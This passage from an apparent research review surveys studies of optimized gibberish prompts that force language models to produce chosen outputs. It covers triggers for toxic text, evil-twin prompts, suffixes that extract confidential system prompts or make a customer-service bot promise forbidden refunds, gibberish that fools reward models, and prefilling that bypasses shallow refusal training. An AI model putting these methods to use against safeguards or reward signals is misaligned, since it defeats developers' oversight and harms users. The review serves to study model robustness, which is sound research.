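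These results look more like a model continuing a hateful web page than one that has broken down. The outputs were fluent and the kind of text people write, so they stay within the range bound. The final word also kept its ordinary meaning, since changing the group it named changed the target of the abuse.

Subhash and colleagues also studied two less reliable triggers, one meant to produce anti-vaccination text and the other claims that the Earth is flat. Some outputs supported vaccination or described the Earth as round. Inside GPT-2, the average activations for these triggers were close to those for text on both sides of the argument. The triggers seem to have set the topic but not the opinion, as a few keywords might.

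Wallace and colleagues found a similar pattern in models trained for narrower tasks. One model was trained to judge whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. Adding the word "nobody" to second sentences that did follow made the model label 99.43% of them as contradictions. "Nobody" was the word most strongly associated with contradiction in the training data, so the attack exploited a real regularity that the model had learned too well. This only partly explains the triggers against question-answering models, because some of their tokens had little or no association with the answers.

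### Forcing an exact output

In *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) set a harder task for two larger base models, GPT-2-large (762 million parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). They collected 992 toxic comments of one to three tokens and, for each, searched for a prompt of two to eight tokens that the model would complete with exactly that comment. The prompt could not share any token with the comment, which ruled out copying.

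For three-token comments, every search method failed more often than it succeeded. Some comments may have no prompt that produces them, so Jones and colleagues also calculated success rates using only the comments for which at least one method had found a prompt. On GPT-2, their method then succeeded 58% of the time and an older one 29%. As with the early attacks on chat models, a failed search is weak evidence that the model is resistant.

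Jones and colleagues also searched for prompts that produced the names of the 100 serving US senators. Their method succeeded 72% of the time on GPT-2 and 58% on GPT-J. Some of the prompts were ordinary text. For example, GPT-2 completed "Oklahoma Senator" with John Cornyn, who represents Texas. The search found this ordinary factual mistake because it accepts any prompt that produces the target name.

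Prompts found on GPT-J were more natural than those found on GPT-2, according to both human readers and GPT-3's probabilities, although the search did not reward readability. A better language model may produce a given text only after a more sensible context, but comparing two models cannot establish this. When Jones and colleagues tested 100 of the successful GPT-2 prompts on GPT-3, it produced the same first token for half of them and a toxic output for a fifth.

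Success in these experiments is easier than it sounds because the model always outputs its most probable next token. If each of the three tokens in a target has a probability of 0.3 and no rival token has more than 0.2, the model will produce the target every time. If it instead sampled tokens according to their probabilities, as chat applications commonly do, it would produce the target only 2.7% of the time. The context-by-context bound concerns the whole distribution, so a forced output may depart much less from human behavior than it appears to.

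### The reachable set

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, studied how far a prompt can steer a base model in general, using ideas from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering systems such as aircraft. They start with a fixed text x and let a controller put up to k tokens of its choice in front of it. The reachable set is everything the controller can make the model write next:

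R_k(x) = { y : some string u of at most k tokens makes the model continue u + x with y }

Bhargava and colleagues tested three base models, Falcon-7B, Falcon-40B and Llama-7B, with three kinds of target. x was a passage from Wikipedia, y was a single token and k was at most 10. The models again always picked their most probable token.

| Target token | Share reached with at most 10 control tokens |
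|---|---|
| The token that really came next in Wikipedia | Over 97% on all three models |
| One of the model's 75 likeliest next tokens | At least 85% on all three models |
| A token drawn evenly from all ranks, likeliest to least likely | 46.43% on Falcon-7B |

The last row is the most informative because almost all of its targets were tokens to which the model assigned very low probability. Falcon's vocabulary has about 65,000 tokens, so a token drawn uniformly at random is among the 75 most likely only about once in 900 draws. The search still made nearly half of these targets the most likely next token. Among the targets it reached, the unlikely ones needed no more control tokens than the likely ones, and some of the least likely tokens in the vocabulary needed four or fewer.

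The true reachable set may be larger, because the search can miss strings that work. Bhargava and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the reachable set, but only for a single attention layer, the part of a network that moves information between tokens. Part of the fixed text's contribution to the layer's output may point away from the desired output. The control tokens have to cancel this part, and their combined effect is at most proportional to their number. If the part is too large, no string of k control tokens can produce the desired output. The theorem does not cover a whole language model, which has many such layers with other operations between them.

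These experiments confirm on real models that a token's low probability in a normal context gives little protection against a search for a string that produces it. The argument about average error showed only that this was possible. The experiments do not show that the predictor malfunctions, because a readable instruction to end the passage with "teapot" could also make "teapot" the most likely next word, and a human writer might follow it. Producing a single token is also much easier than producing a sentence, where the string has to keep steering the model at every step.

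In an earlier theoretical paper, *Taming AI Bots* (2023), Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues argued that a suitable prompt can steer a well-trained model to any meaning, but they restricted the theory to sentences that a person could have spoken and would understand. Bhargava and colleagues quote them as saying that gibberish puts a model outside its training distribution, where the theory cannot predict what is reachable.

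### Nonsense that replaces a readable prompt

An optimized string can also imitate a normal prompt. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, start with a natural prompt n, such as a request to describe how stars form, and let the model write 100 replies to it. They then search for a garbled prompt g that makes those same replies as probable as possible. This amounts to minimizing an estimate of the KL divergence between the replies to the two prompts:

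d(n, g) = average of [ log p(r | n) − log p(r | g) ] over replies r written after n

The first term does not depend on g, so the search can omit it. Melamed and colleagues call the result an evil twin of the original prompt.

Their main results come from Vicuna, a chat model. For comparison, they showed GPT-4 the same 100 replies and asked it to guess the prompt. For the request about stars, GPT-4 guessed a readable question with a divergence of 16.3. The twin, which contained the word "stars" among broken pieces of other words, had a divergence of 4.4. Searches that started from GPT-4's guess ended with a lower divergence than that guess for 92% of the 100 prompts, compared with 54% for searches that started from arbitrary tokens.

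A divergence of 4.4 is weaker evidence than it looks, because a twin could have that divergence and lead to the original kind of reply only 1.2% of the time (−log 0.012 is about 4.4). A separate check gives better evidence that the twins work. GPT-4 rated the replies to 100 twins on a three-point scale and gave 71 of Vicuna's own replies the top rating, for answering the original prompt faithfully. The twins also transferred to other models, where 75 replies from Gemini Pro, 62 from GPT-4 and 36 from Claude 3 Haiku received the top rating. Since these twins had started from GPT-4's readable guesses, words left over from those guesses may explain some of the transfer.

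The base-model results come from Pythia, a family of models of different sizes trained on the same text in the same order. Here the search started from arbitrary tokens. Twins found on larger models worked very well on smaller ones, but those found on smaller models transferred less well to larger ones. A string that exploits an accidental fault in one network should usually fail on another. Models with identical training data may share some faults, though, so this transfer is weaker evidence against accidental faults than transfer between unrelated base models would be.

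Gibberish prompts can draw more correct answers from a base model than prompts written by people. In *Unnatural language processing*, Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) tested two of Meta's base models on simple facts, such as which continent a place belongs to. The prompts were either phrases written by people or five-token strings found by search. On the smaller model, OPT-350m, the human phrases led to the right answer 29.5% of the time and the strings 43.4%. On OPT-1.3b, the figures were 28.8% and 46.1%. The search had an advantage because it learned from 1,000 known facts of each kind. Even so, a model whose predictions had broken down would not retrieve more facts than usual.

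The strings were off-distribution inputs. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token at each step. Kervadec and colleagues measured a perplexity of 400 to 600 for the human prompts and 30,000 to 41,000 for the strings. A model that assigned equal probability to every token in its vocabulary would have a perplexity of 50,265.

Kervadec and colleagues also ran the search on copies of OPT-1.3b with random, untrained parameters. The five-token strings it found achieved 0% accuracy in nearly all cases, so the strings that work on the pretrained model rely on something it learned in pretraining.

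### Which tokens do the work

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed study of what the strings contain in *Evil twins are not that evil*. They had Pythia-6.9B continue passages from Wikipedia, then searched for a ten-token string that would produce exactly the same continuation as each passage. They found 208 strings, whose continuations averaged about eight tokens.

They first deleted every token they could without changing the continuation. This shortened 73.2% of the strings, which lost 2.6 tokens on average. The search has to fill all ten positions, so some tokens are probably padding. They could almost never remove the last token. Most pairs of neighboring tokens inside the strings never occur in Pythia's training text, but the pair formed by the string's last token and the continuation's first token is about as common as pairs in normal writing. For example,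 one string ended with an opening quotation mark, and its continuation was a sentence from a film review.

Rakotonirina and colleagues then replaced each remaining token in turn with each of the 10,000 most common tokens. Many tokens were fillers, which they could replace with any of dozens or hundreds of unrelated tokens. Others were keywords with only a few substitutes, usually related in meaning, such as "Iran" for "Tehran". Some replacements changed the continuation sensibly. When "Toronto" replaced "Phoenix" in one string, the model wrote "the largest city in Canada" instead of "the largest city in Arizona".

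Normal prompts behaved similarly. Rakotonirina and colleagues could delete an average of 61% of the tokens in the original Wikipedia passages without changing the continuation, often leaving a list of disconnected words. The model appears to rely on a few informative words and the final token, and to make little use of grammar. On this account, an optimized string looks like gibberish because the search keeps what the model uses and does not select for readability.

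This is good evidence that the predictor is continuing strange text correctly, or at least in its usual way. But the choice of targets favored that result, because every target was a sentence that Pythia had already generated after a normal passage. A sentence with no natural context might require a less meaningful string.

The studies disagree about how much each token matters. Melamed and colleagues replaced tokens with a marker for unknown text and found that this generally disturbed the twins more than the natural prompts, and that very few tokens were dispensable. Rakotonirina and colleagues tried thousands of replacements and found at least one harmless substitute for 76.4% of tokens. The marker is an odd input, which may explain part of the difference.

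Results on word order were also mixed. Melamed and colleagues found that, on every Pythia model, shuffling changed the replies to natural prompts more than the replies to twins. Rakotonirina and colleagues found that shuffling a string almost always stopped the model from producing the exact continuation, even when the last token stayed in place. Both findings can hold because a shuffled string may still lead to the same general topic without leading to the same eight tokens.

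### Base and instruction-tuned models compared

Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, made evil twins for 17 open models of up to 3 billion parameters, including eight base models and their instruction-tuned versions. As in the earlier twin experiments, the target texts were each model's own replies to harmless prompts.

In the base models, the most influential token in a twin was most often a punctuation mark, usually near the end. Nouns were the largest group among the less influential tokens, and in the instruction-tuned models they were the largest group at every level of influence. Natural prompts depended on punctuation and nouns in much the same way. In the two models whose training text the researchers could check, twins used rarer tokens than natural prompts did. The researchers suggest that rare tokens may have stronger effects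 because the model has had less training on them, which would be a small malfunction of the predictor.

The researchers also compared how each network processes a twin and its original. After each layer, they converted the activations into next-token probabilities and measured the KL divergence between the two prompts' distributions. In the instruction-tuned models, the predictions started out similar, diverged in the middle layers and converged sharply near the end. In the base models, they tended to differ more from the start, but also converged in the last layers. So a model can give similar replies to two prompts while processing them differently. A simple classifier could distinguish twins from natural prompts with high accuracy using a few activations.

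A model may process gibberish differently from natural text without malfunctioning. When the researchers switched off the activations that best distinguished the two kinds of prompt, the model's handling of natural prompts worsened about as much as its handling of twins in most layers. Kervadec and colleagues had suggested that models process nonsense through a separate pathway, partly because the units typical of their strings responded to computer code and symbols. That evidence comes from only four such units in each model, and the difference was smaller in the larger model. Code and symbols are also common on web pages, so these units may just reflect an unusual kind of document.

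The pairs also allow a rough comparison of how easily the search finds twins in each model. The researchers ran the search on 1,200 prompts per model and kept the twins with a divergence of at most 10.

| Model | Twins kept, base version | Twins kept, instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 1,156 | 1,068 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 891 | 765 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 638 | 624 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 671 | 1,081 |
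| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 532 | 1,079 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 1,144 | 1,079 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 1,073 | 1,118 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 887 | 682 |

The search kept more twins for the base version in five pairs and more for the instruction-tuned version in three. If optimized strings worked mainly by defeating later training, base models should have had far fewer twins, but only the Qwen models fit that pattern. The comparison is loose because the two versions of a model write different replies, so the search has different targets for each. Instruction tuning can also make replies more uniform, which may make them easier to match.

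A cleaner test would run the same search for the same target texts on a base model and on the chat model made from it. Carlini and colleagues came close to this in their early attacks on LLaMA and Vicuna, but their search was weak and their targets were toxic text, which Vicuna's training discouraged. Harmless targets, which later experiments on chat models have used, would show whether the chat model is harder to steer in general or only harder to steer toward toxic text.

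Changing how a model is trained to predict text can also affect how often attacks succeed. *Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs* (2025) reports attacks on models that complete simple stories. The attack strings were gibberish, as usual, but they succeeded less often against every model trained with a modified method than against the one trained in the ordinary way. The attacks did not involve refusals, so at least some of the weakness in these models came from how they had learned to predict text.

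### The missing human baseline

The context-by-context bound requires comparing a model's continuations with human continuations of the same strings, but none of these experiments includes the human ones. GPT-2 produces a rant after a certain six tokens, and Pythia produces a particular sentence after ten, but without knowing how people would continue those strings, it is hard to say how far the models depart from human behavior, or whether they do at all.

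The closest thing to human data comes from Rakotonirina and colleagues, four researchers who marked the tokens that seemed important in each string. Those tokens had a median of 2 harmless substitutes, compared with 15 for the others, so people can partly see how a string works. But the researchers could see the continuation, and recognizing a connection afterward is much easier than predicting what comes next.

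It is also unclear which people a base model should be compared with. A base model imitates the writers of its training text, and none of them wrote these strings. Readers can guess what follows a string, but that is a different task from writing the text, and they may be worse at it than the model, as in Yudkowsky's example of the prime numbers. A model that uses a clue readers miss may be predicting the writers correctly.

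Researchers could still narrow the question with an experiment on a base model whose training text is public, such as Pythia. They would choose several dozen harmless sentences as targets, half of them likely continuations of real passages and half unconnected to any passage in the study. After finding strings that make the model produce each target, they would show the strings to several hundred people as the surviving beginnings of damaged documents and ask what came next. The controls would be random strings of equally rare tokens and real passages cut down to a few words.

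If 500 people continue the same string and none of them writes the target, the true human probability of the target is below about 0.6%, with 95% confidence. If the model gives the target a probability of 0.9, the KL divergence from people to the model is then at least 2.2, whatever else people write. If the model gives it only 0.027, as in the earlier example of three tokens at 0.3 each, the lower bound is only about 0.01. The researchers would therefore need to record the model's probabilities as well as its top choice.

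Few people would write a given sentence word for word, so a second task should test for weaker signs of a connection. Participants would see the string with ten possible continuations, the target and nine others that are equally long and fluent. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. The researchers would also give the strings to a second base model, trained on the same text from a different random starting point.

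If people chose the target much more often than chance, the string would contain information that a good predictor should use. If they did no better than chance and the second model did not produce the target either, the string would probably be exploiting a fault in the first network. The result would be hardest to interpret if people did no better than chance but both models produced the target. The models might have learned a real pattern in the training text that readers cannot see, or they might share a fault. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to search the training text for similar strings and check what text followed them.

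## Experiments on chat models with targets that no refusal guards

Refusal training doesn't teach a chat model to avoid harmless facts, such as which family a species of moth belongs to. Researchers can therefore run the same suffix search on the same model with harmless targets as a control. If optimized strings work only by removing refusals, they should have little power over harmless text, so finding that they force it as easily as harmful text would mean the weakness is wider than refusal.

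Chat training still makes harmless targets somewhat hard to elicit, because it teaches a model to respond to the user's message, and a fact about moths is an unlikely response to nonsense. As with the base models, a successful string may work as a garbled instruction, so success alone doesn't show that the predictor has malfunctioned.

### Forcing ordinary sentences

Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, ran this control on four chat models. They chose 800 target sentences, 200 each from news headlines, the openings of Wikipedia articles, the openings of corporate emails, and a published collection of toxic sentences. For each target, they searched for a 20-token string to use as the user's entire message. They counted a success if the model, always picking its most probable token, included the target verbatim in its reply.

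| Model | Wikipedia | News headlines | Emails | Toxic sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 66% | 40% | 35% | 81% |
| Vicuna-13B | 71% | 44% | 35% | 77% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 29% | 20% | 55% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 30% | 13% | 13% | 42% |

The strings often made the models produce harmless text, so they must do more than remove refusals. When Cherepanova and Zou sent completely random strings instead, the models typically replied that the message made no sense. A search can therefore find unusual strings that change the models' behavior, even though gibberish in general does not confuse them.

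Short targets were much easier to force than long ones. For targets of up to 10 tokens, the success rate was 91% on Vicuna-7B and 71% on Llama-2-7B-Chat. For targets of more than 22 tokens, it fell below 20% on Vicuna and below 10% on Llama-2. Cherepanova and Zou suggest that the string mainly influences the first few tokens of the reply, after which the model relies more on what it has already written.

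Predictable text also seemed easier to force. The Wikipedia and toxic sentences had the lowest average perplexity and the highest success rates, although individual sentences showed no clear trend. Fewer than 3% of the searches succeeded when the targets were random sequences of tokens. The search may have missed strings that work, but this is some evidence that gibberish cannot make a model produce every possible output. It works best when the target is text that the model is likely to write in some other context.

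### Does safety training apply after gibberish?

Cherepanova and Zou infer from the high success rate on toxic sentences that the models lack alignment on off-distribution prompts. Comparing toxic sentences with Wikipedia sentences cannot establish this, because the two sets differ in length and predictability. In a hypothetical case, the search might make a model without safety training produce 80% of the toxic sentences and 40% of the Wikipedia sentences. If safety training lowered the first figure to 55% and left the second unchanged, it would have given substantial protection, and the results would look just like those for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

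The size of the gap also depends on how success is measured. When Cherepanova and Zou counted any reply close enough in meaning to the target as a success, the rates on Llama-2-7B-Chat were 60% for toxic sentences and 51% for Wikipedia sentences. On Vicuna-13B, the Wikipedia sentences became slightly easier to force than the toxic ones, at 84% against 80%.

Other results in the study support the inference better. Cherepanova and Zou also asked the models in plain words to repeat each target, and measured the target's average log loss per token after each kind of prompt (a lower loss means a more probable target).

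| Model and prompt | Wikipedia | Toxic sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, readable request | 1.90 | 2.50 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, optimized string | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat, readable request | 1.57 | 2.19 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat, optimized string | 0.53 | 0.45 |

After a readable request, both models assigned lower probability to the toxic sentences than to the Wikipedia ones, as we would expect from safety training. After gibberish, the difference disappeared and even reversed slightly. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the search selected the gibberish for low loss, while nobody tuned the readable requests. Still, it suggests that safety training has less effect after gibberish than after plain language.

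Comparing Llama-2-Chat with Vicuna also suggests that Llama's greater resistance is general and not specific to toxic sentences. Meta trained Llama-2-Chat extensively for safety, while Vicuna's developers mainly trained it on conversations that users had shared. If the extra safety training gave special protection against toxic output, Llama's advantage should be largest for the toxic sentences. At 7 billion parameters, the attack's success rate was 26 points lower on Llama than on Vicuna for both toxic and Wikipedia sentences. At 13 billion, the gap was 35 points for toxic sentences and 41 for Wikipedia sentences. This is only rough evidence, because the two families started from different base models.

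Later training can affect what a model writes after gibberish. Cherepanova and Zou tested 60 sentences about Harry Potter as targets on Llama-2-7B and on a version that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget the books. The success rate was 66% on the original and 36% on the fine-tuned version. They did not run the same before-and-after test for refusal training.

These experiments favor two explanations at once. A failure of refusal can't explain why the attacks force models to write harmless sentences, so something else must be involved. But toxic sentences had no special protection, as we would expect if refusal training fails to generalize to gibberish.

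### What the strings contain

On average, about 2 of the 20 tokens in each string also appeared in its target, although strings that shared more tokens were not significantly more successful. Strings for Wikipedia sentences often included fragments such as "wiki", which never appeared in the targets, and some strings for headlines included "news" or "title". These fragments are sensible clues to the kind of document that would contain the target, which supports the explanation that the predictor is correctly continuing strange text.

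Some of the replies fit this explanation too. In one failed attempt, the target was a sentence attributing an album called *Moskva* to the pop group Glukoza. Vicuna wrote almost the same sentence but named a different Russian band, so the string had conveyed the subject but not the full text. In another case, Llama-2 produced the target headline and then described the user's message as code for generating a title.

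The strings were also fragile. Removing or replacing one token made more than 70% of the successful ones fail, and deleting all the punctuation made 97% fail. This is compatible with the finding that most strings for the base model Pythia contained tokens that could be deleted without breaking them. Those researchers searched for such tokens and found about two in every ten, whereas Cherepanova and Zou picked tokens at random. A random choice would land on a deletable token only about a fifth of the time, so most random deletions should break a string in both studies.

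A prompt's fragility is weak evidence of a malfunction, since people can usually understand a message with a word missing. But any prompt looks fragile when the model must reply with an exact sentence, because one changed word in the reply counts as a failure.

Cherepanova and Zou also compared the models' internal states at the last token of each prompt by projecting them onto two dimensions. In the Llama models, optimized strings, random strings and natural prompts formed separate clusters. In the Vicuna models, the optimized strings lay between the other two. Strings from an older search method clustered with the other optimized strings, so the clustering is not specific to one algorithm. The models evidently process optimized strings differently from random ones, but, as with the base models, this does not establish a malfunction.

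### Numbers, refunds and forced refusals

In *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything*, Geiping, Stein and colleagues (2024) tried a much wider range of targets, mostly on Llama-2-7B-Chat. In their simplest test, the target was a long random number. When they asked for it in plain words, the model refused and described the digits as harmful. Refusal therefore guarded even this target by accident, partly because the system prompt (the instructions an application places before the conversation) was overcautious. When they sent an optimized string instead, the model produced the number every time.

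Geiping and colleagues sampled 50 replies instead of always taking the most probable token, so the string had shifted nearly all of the model's probability to the target. People are unlikely to all write the same long number after that string, so this result is among the clearest evidence that a chat model can violate the context-by-context bound without producing anything harmful.

Two differences between the studies may explain why this result looks inconsistent with Cherepanova and Zou's near-total failure to force random tokens. A random digit is one of only ten possibilities, compared with 32,000 for a random token, and the studies used strings of very different lengths. Geiping and colleagues also found that longer numbers were generally harder to force.

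Their other strings had very different effects:

- A customer service chatbot promised a refund that its instructions forbade.
- The model stated that a character from a television comedy was president of the United States.
- It repeated confidential system prompts, including ones that the search had never used.
- It ended its reply immediately, whatever the user had asked.
- It wrote an average of 6,019 tokens, compared with 128 normally.
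- It refused, whatever came before the string.

The last item is the opposite of a jailbreak, so removing refusals cannot explain it. The shorter strings of this kind contained readable words about weapons or dangerous requests, which should make a model with refusal training refuse. These strings seem to work through their meaning, although the longer ones were harder to interpret.

The very long replies look more like a malfunction. The target was a friendly greeting repeated many times, but once the model departed from its usual format, it wrote gibberish without stopping. The model recovered after other attacks. When a string forced it to swear, it sometimes then objected to the language, apparently attributing the words to the user.

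Many strings resembled computer code, and the model responded as if it were completing a program. Some contained an opening bracket, and the model often returned to normal behavior after closing it. Others imitated the markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's. Geiping and colleagues attribute many of the attacks to pretraining on code. If they are right, these attacks exploit something the pretrained model learned correctly, since a command to print a phrase is usually followed by that phrase.

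Tokens associated with code helped the attacks but were not essential. When the goal was to make the model reveal its system prompt, attacks succeeded 73% of the time with ordinary keyboard characters, 60% when the researchers excluded code tokens, and 25% when they allowed only English words.

They also noticed that certain rare tokens appeared often. Developers build a model's vocabulary from a sample of text, and if the sample is unrepresentative, the vocabulary can include strings that hardly occur in the training text. The model is then barely trained on these "glitch tokens" and may behave erratically when one appears in its input. Melamed and colleagues gave the same reason for the rare tokens in their evil twins. Developers could fix this fault in the predictor by removing the tokens. But the only evidence that the attacks exploit glitch tokens is that they are common in successful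 strings. Some attacks that used only symbols also worked, so glitch tokens cannot be the whole explanation.

### Strings that work on only one model

*TRAP* (Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues, 2024) uses optimized suffixes to help a company check whether someone else's application secretly runs on the company's model. The company asks the application for a random number and adds a suffix that makes its own model choose a particular one. Other models should answer with that number only by chance.

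With four-digit numbers, the chosen number appeared in 95.2% of valid answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat, 97.0% from Vicuna-7B and 100% from Guanaco-7B. With five digits, the rates were 76.8%, 75.5% and 96.0%. The suffixes hardly ever worked on the other models in the test. Even the 13-billion-parameter version of the same chat model never produced the chosen number when the suffix had succeeded on the 7-billion version.

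At first, the search tended to put hints in the suffix, such as the number spelled out in words or in another language. Gubri and colleagues therefore banned digits and 445 words associated with numbers. Without any bans, other models gave the number chosen for Llama-2-7B-Chat 3.82% of the time, compared with 0.13% with the full list banned. In one case where they had banned only digits, the suffix for the target 4713 included "forty", "seven" and "XIII". Guanaco-13B, which the search had not used, consistently answered 4713.

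This is good evidence that two of the explanations can apply to the same kind of attack. Other models can use the information in suffixes with hints, as we would expect if the predictor is continuing strange text correctly. Suffixes without obvious hints still work, but almost only on one network, which fits the explanation that they exploit that network's own faults.

The fault may be small, because any number is a reasonable answer to a request for a random number. Even without a suffix, Llama-2-13B-Chat always answered 4529 under its default system prompt, whereas people would give a variety of answers. Unrelated changes to that prompt were enough to change its answer.

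Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test in *ProFLingo*, searching for nonsense prefixes that made a model answer simple factual questions incorrectly, for instance by saying that the sun rises in the north. They built the prefixes from fragments of words and excluded the key word of the wrong answer. Some meaning can still get through, since their example for "north" contains "norte", Spanish for "north". The prefixes worked significantly more often on models fine-tuned from the original than on unrelated models, which also suggests that they exploit features of a particular network.

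Newer models have the same weakness. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) used 128 prefixes of this kind made for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. A small base model could filter them out by their high perplexity, with almost no effect on ordinary questions. So a base model's probabilities can show that an input is abnormal.

Gibberish can also mislead reward models, which score outputs during preference training. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) describes training a language model to find inputs that receive high scores. On a leading reward model, the resulting gibberish outscored GPT-5's answers in 97.6% of cases with one version of the method and in every case with another. Reward models do not refuse anything, so this failure on inputs unlike their training data does not involve refusal. But they learn to score after pretraining, so their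 errors reveal little about the pretrained language model they started from.

### Garbled text that carries meaning

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, give the best evidence that some nonsense is meaningful to models. They shuffled the words of a readable passage, added stray symbols, and searched for a garbled version that two chat models could translate back into the original. They then gave the garbled passage to various models and asked a question about it in plain English.

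One set of passages stated facts about invented companies and people, so the models could not answer from memory. The other consisted of 100 fairly simple arithmetic problems. The table shows average accuracy on five models that the search had not used, including GPT-4o.

| Passage | Invented facts | Arithmetic problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 98% | 88% |
| Shuffled words with stray symbols | 54% | 27% |
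| Optimized garbled text | 80% | 54% |

The shuffled passages contained all the original words, yet the models did much better with the optimized versions. The search must have added something useful, such as an order that shows which number belongs to which object. In one problem, for example, a girl collects seven starfish with five arms each and one with fourteen, and a list of the words and numbers is not enough to solve it. When Duan and colleagues kept only the most influential 70% of the tokens, in their original order, four models solved 12% to 25% of the arithmetic problems, compared with 41% to 75% for the optimized text.

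Measurements inside one model suggest how this works. Removing the original passage's words from the garbled passage usually changed the model's final activations more than removing the added noise did. As the model read the question, its internal representation of the garbled passage also moved closer to its representation of the original. Duan and colleagues conclude that models pick out the relevant words and use the question to work out how they fit together.

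Models could also learn from garbled text. Duan and colleagues fine-tuned three base models on about 1,000 example conversations with garbled instructions and normal answers. In direct comparisons, these models did about as well as models trained on readable instructions, winning 49.7% of the time on average. Models can learn a good deal from the answers alone, which makes this result less surprising. On a broad set of tests, Llama-3-8B scored 55.7% after training on readable instructions, 54.7% on garbled ones and 51.6% on none.

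An arithmetic experiment separates the effects better. After training on garbled problems, models solved 31.8% of new garbled problems on average, compared with 20.6% after training on the readable versions and 11.9% after training with random tokens in place of the problems. So the garbled problems contained patterns that helped the models read other garbled problems.

These results clearly favor the third explanation, that the predictor is making sensible use of strange text. They are also little evidence against any imitation bound, because a patient person could probably recover some of the same facts from the jumbled words, although Duan and colleagues did not test this.

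But Duan and colleagues searched specifically for strings that models could translate, and most of the meaning came from words left over from the original. When they removed those words, performance fell significantly. A suffix that forces a random number comes from a search with a different aim and need not contain any meaning. The finding that some gibberish is meaningful to models also doesn't show that jailbreak suffixes are meaningful to them.

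### Why chat models cannot settle what base models do

All the forced sentences and numbers in *Talking Nonsense*, *Coercing LLMs* and TRAP came from chat models, so they don't show whether the base models have the same weakness. Refusal plays little part in these results, but chat training changes much more than refusal. It teaches a model to look for an instruction in the user's message, and a garbled string may work as an instruction to repeat something. Cherepanova and Zou suggest that Vicuna was easier to manipulate because its extensive training in helpfulness made it more responsive to strange inputs. Strings that imitate turn markers also depend on a format that the model learned in chat training.

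The weakness could therefore come from pretraining, instruction tuning, or both. Chat training might also hide a weakness of the base model, just as training a model to forget Harry Potter made it harder to force the model to produce sentences about the books.

Jin and colleagues found their prefixes on base versions of Llama-2 and Mistral, and the prefixes often still worked after other developers fine-tuned those models. Refusal training cannot have created this fault, because the search found it in base models. But *SRAF* (2025) reports that such prefixes transferred poorly to versions fine-tuned for code or finance, or given different alignment training.

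Duan and colleagues tested two base models on their garbled arithmetic problems, giving each model eight readable examples to show the format. Mistral-7B solved 38% of the garbled problems and 71% of the originals, and Llama-3-8B solved 42% and 87%. Models therefore don't need chat training to use garbled text. This supports the third explanation for base models too, but only for strings that a search had chosen for their meaning.

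## What refusal training changes in a base model

Researchers have separated the change in refusal from the other effects of chat training by comparing chat models with their base models one output token at a time, and by checking whether the base models already refused. Chat training mainly changes the first few words of a reply. Many base models already refuse some harmful requests, so a suffix that defeats refusal may defeat something the model learned in pretraining.

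### The first few tokens of a reply

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their chat versions on 330 harmful requests. The chat models' refusals were very uniform. Llama's began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma's with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

To compare the models beyond the opening, the researchers had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 write harmful answers to the same requests. They then gave the chat model and the base model the request x and the first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer y, and measured how far apart their predictions for the next token were:

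d_k = KL divergence from chat( · | x, y₁ … y_{k−1}) to base( · | x, y₁ … y_{k−1})

When k is 1, the divergence measures how differently the base and chat models begin a reply, and at later positions it measures how differently they continue one that has already begun to comply. In both families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than afterward, so once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model continues it much as the base model would.

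Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, where the divergence started at about 1.8 and fell to about 0.5. For a sense of scale, suppose that a base model opens with a refusal 20% of the time, and that training raises this to 97% and changes nothing else. If refusals and other replies begin with different tokens, the divergence at the first token is

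0.97 × log(0.97 / 0.2) + 0.03 × log(0.03 / 0.8) ≈ 1.4

and it is zero at every later position. The real divergence never reaches zero, but much of what remains may be a matter of style. The tokens that the base model favored more than the chat model were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words.

If refusal training changes little except the opening of a reply, a base model given a refusal opening should behave almost as safely as a chat model. Qi and colleagues tested this by writing the first words of the reply and letting the base model continue. The table shows how often GPT-4 judged the resulting replies harmful.

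| Opening supplied to the base model | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Starting the base models' replies with "I apologize, but I cannot" brought their rates of harmful replies close to those of the chat versions, which were 0% and 2.1% without any supplied opening. People who write those words seldom go on to give the instructions, and a base model learns this pattern from ordinary text. It can already complete a refusal before refusal training, which makes it much more likely to start one.

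The reverse test gave a less complete result. When Qi and colleagues started Llama-2-7B-Chat's response with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the model produced harmful content 42.1% of the time. With 40 tokens, the rate was 57.0%. In the remaining cases the model avoided harmful content despite the compliant start, so its training must affect more than the opening of a response.

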